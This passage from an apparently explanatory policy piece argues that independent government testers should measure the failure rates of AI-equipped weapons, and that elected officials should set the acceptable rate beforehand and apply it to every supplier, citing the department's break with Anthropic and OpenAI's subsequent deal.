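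That leaves testers inside government who don't answer to the people buying the weapon, such as the Pentagon's office for operational testing. With enough money and access, the office could measure how often a weapon fails, using what the supplier knows about the model's weaknesses. But elected politicians should decide what failure rate is acceptable, because that decision weighs soldiers' lives against civilians'. They should decide before they see the results, or they will be tempted to accept whatever rate the weapon has just achieved.

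The same test would have to apply to every supplier. Hours after the department broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department with AI. Anthropic could keep Claude out of a weapon by refusing, but it couldn't stop the department from using another model that might be no more reliable.
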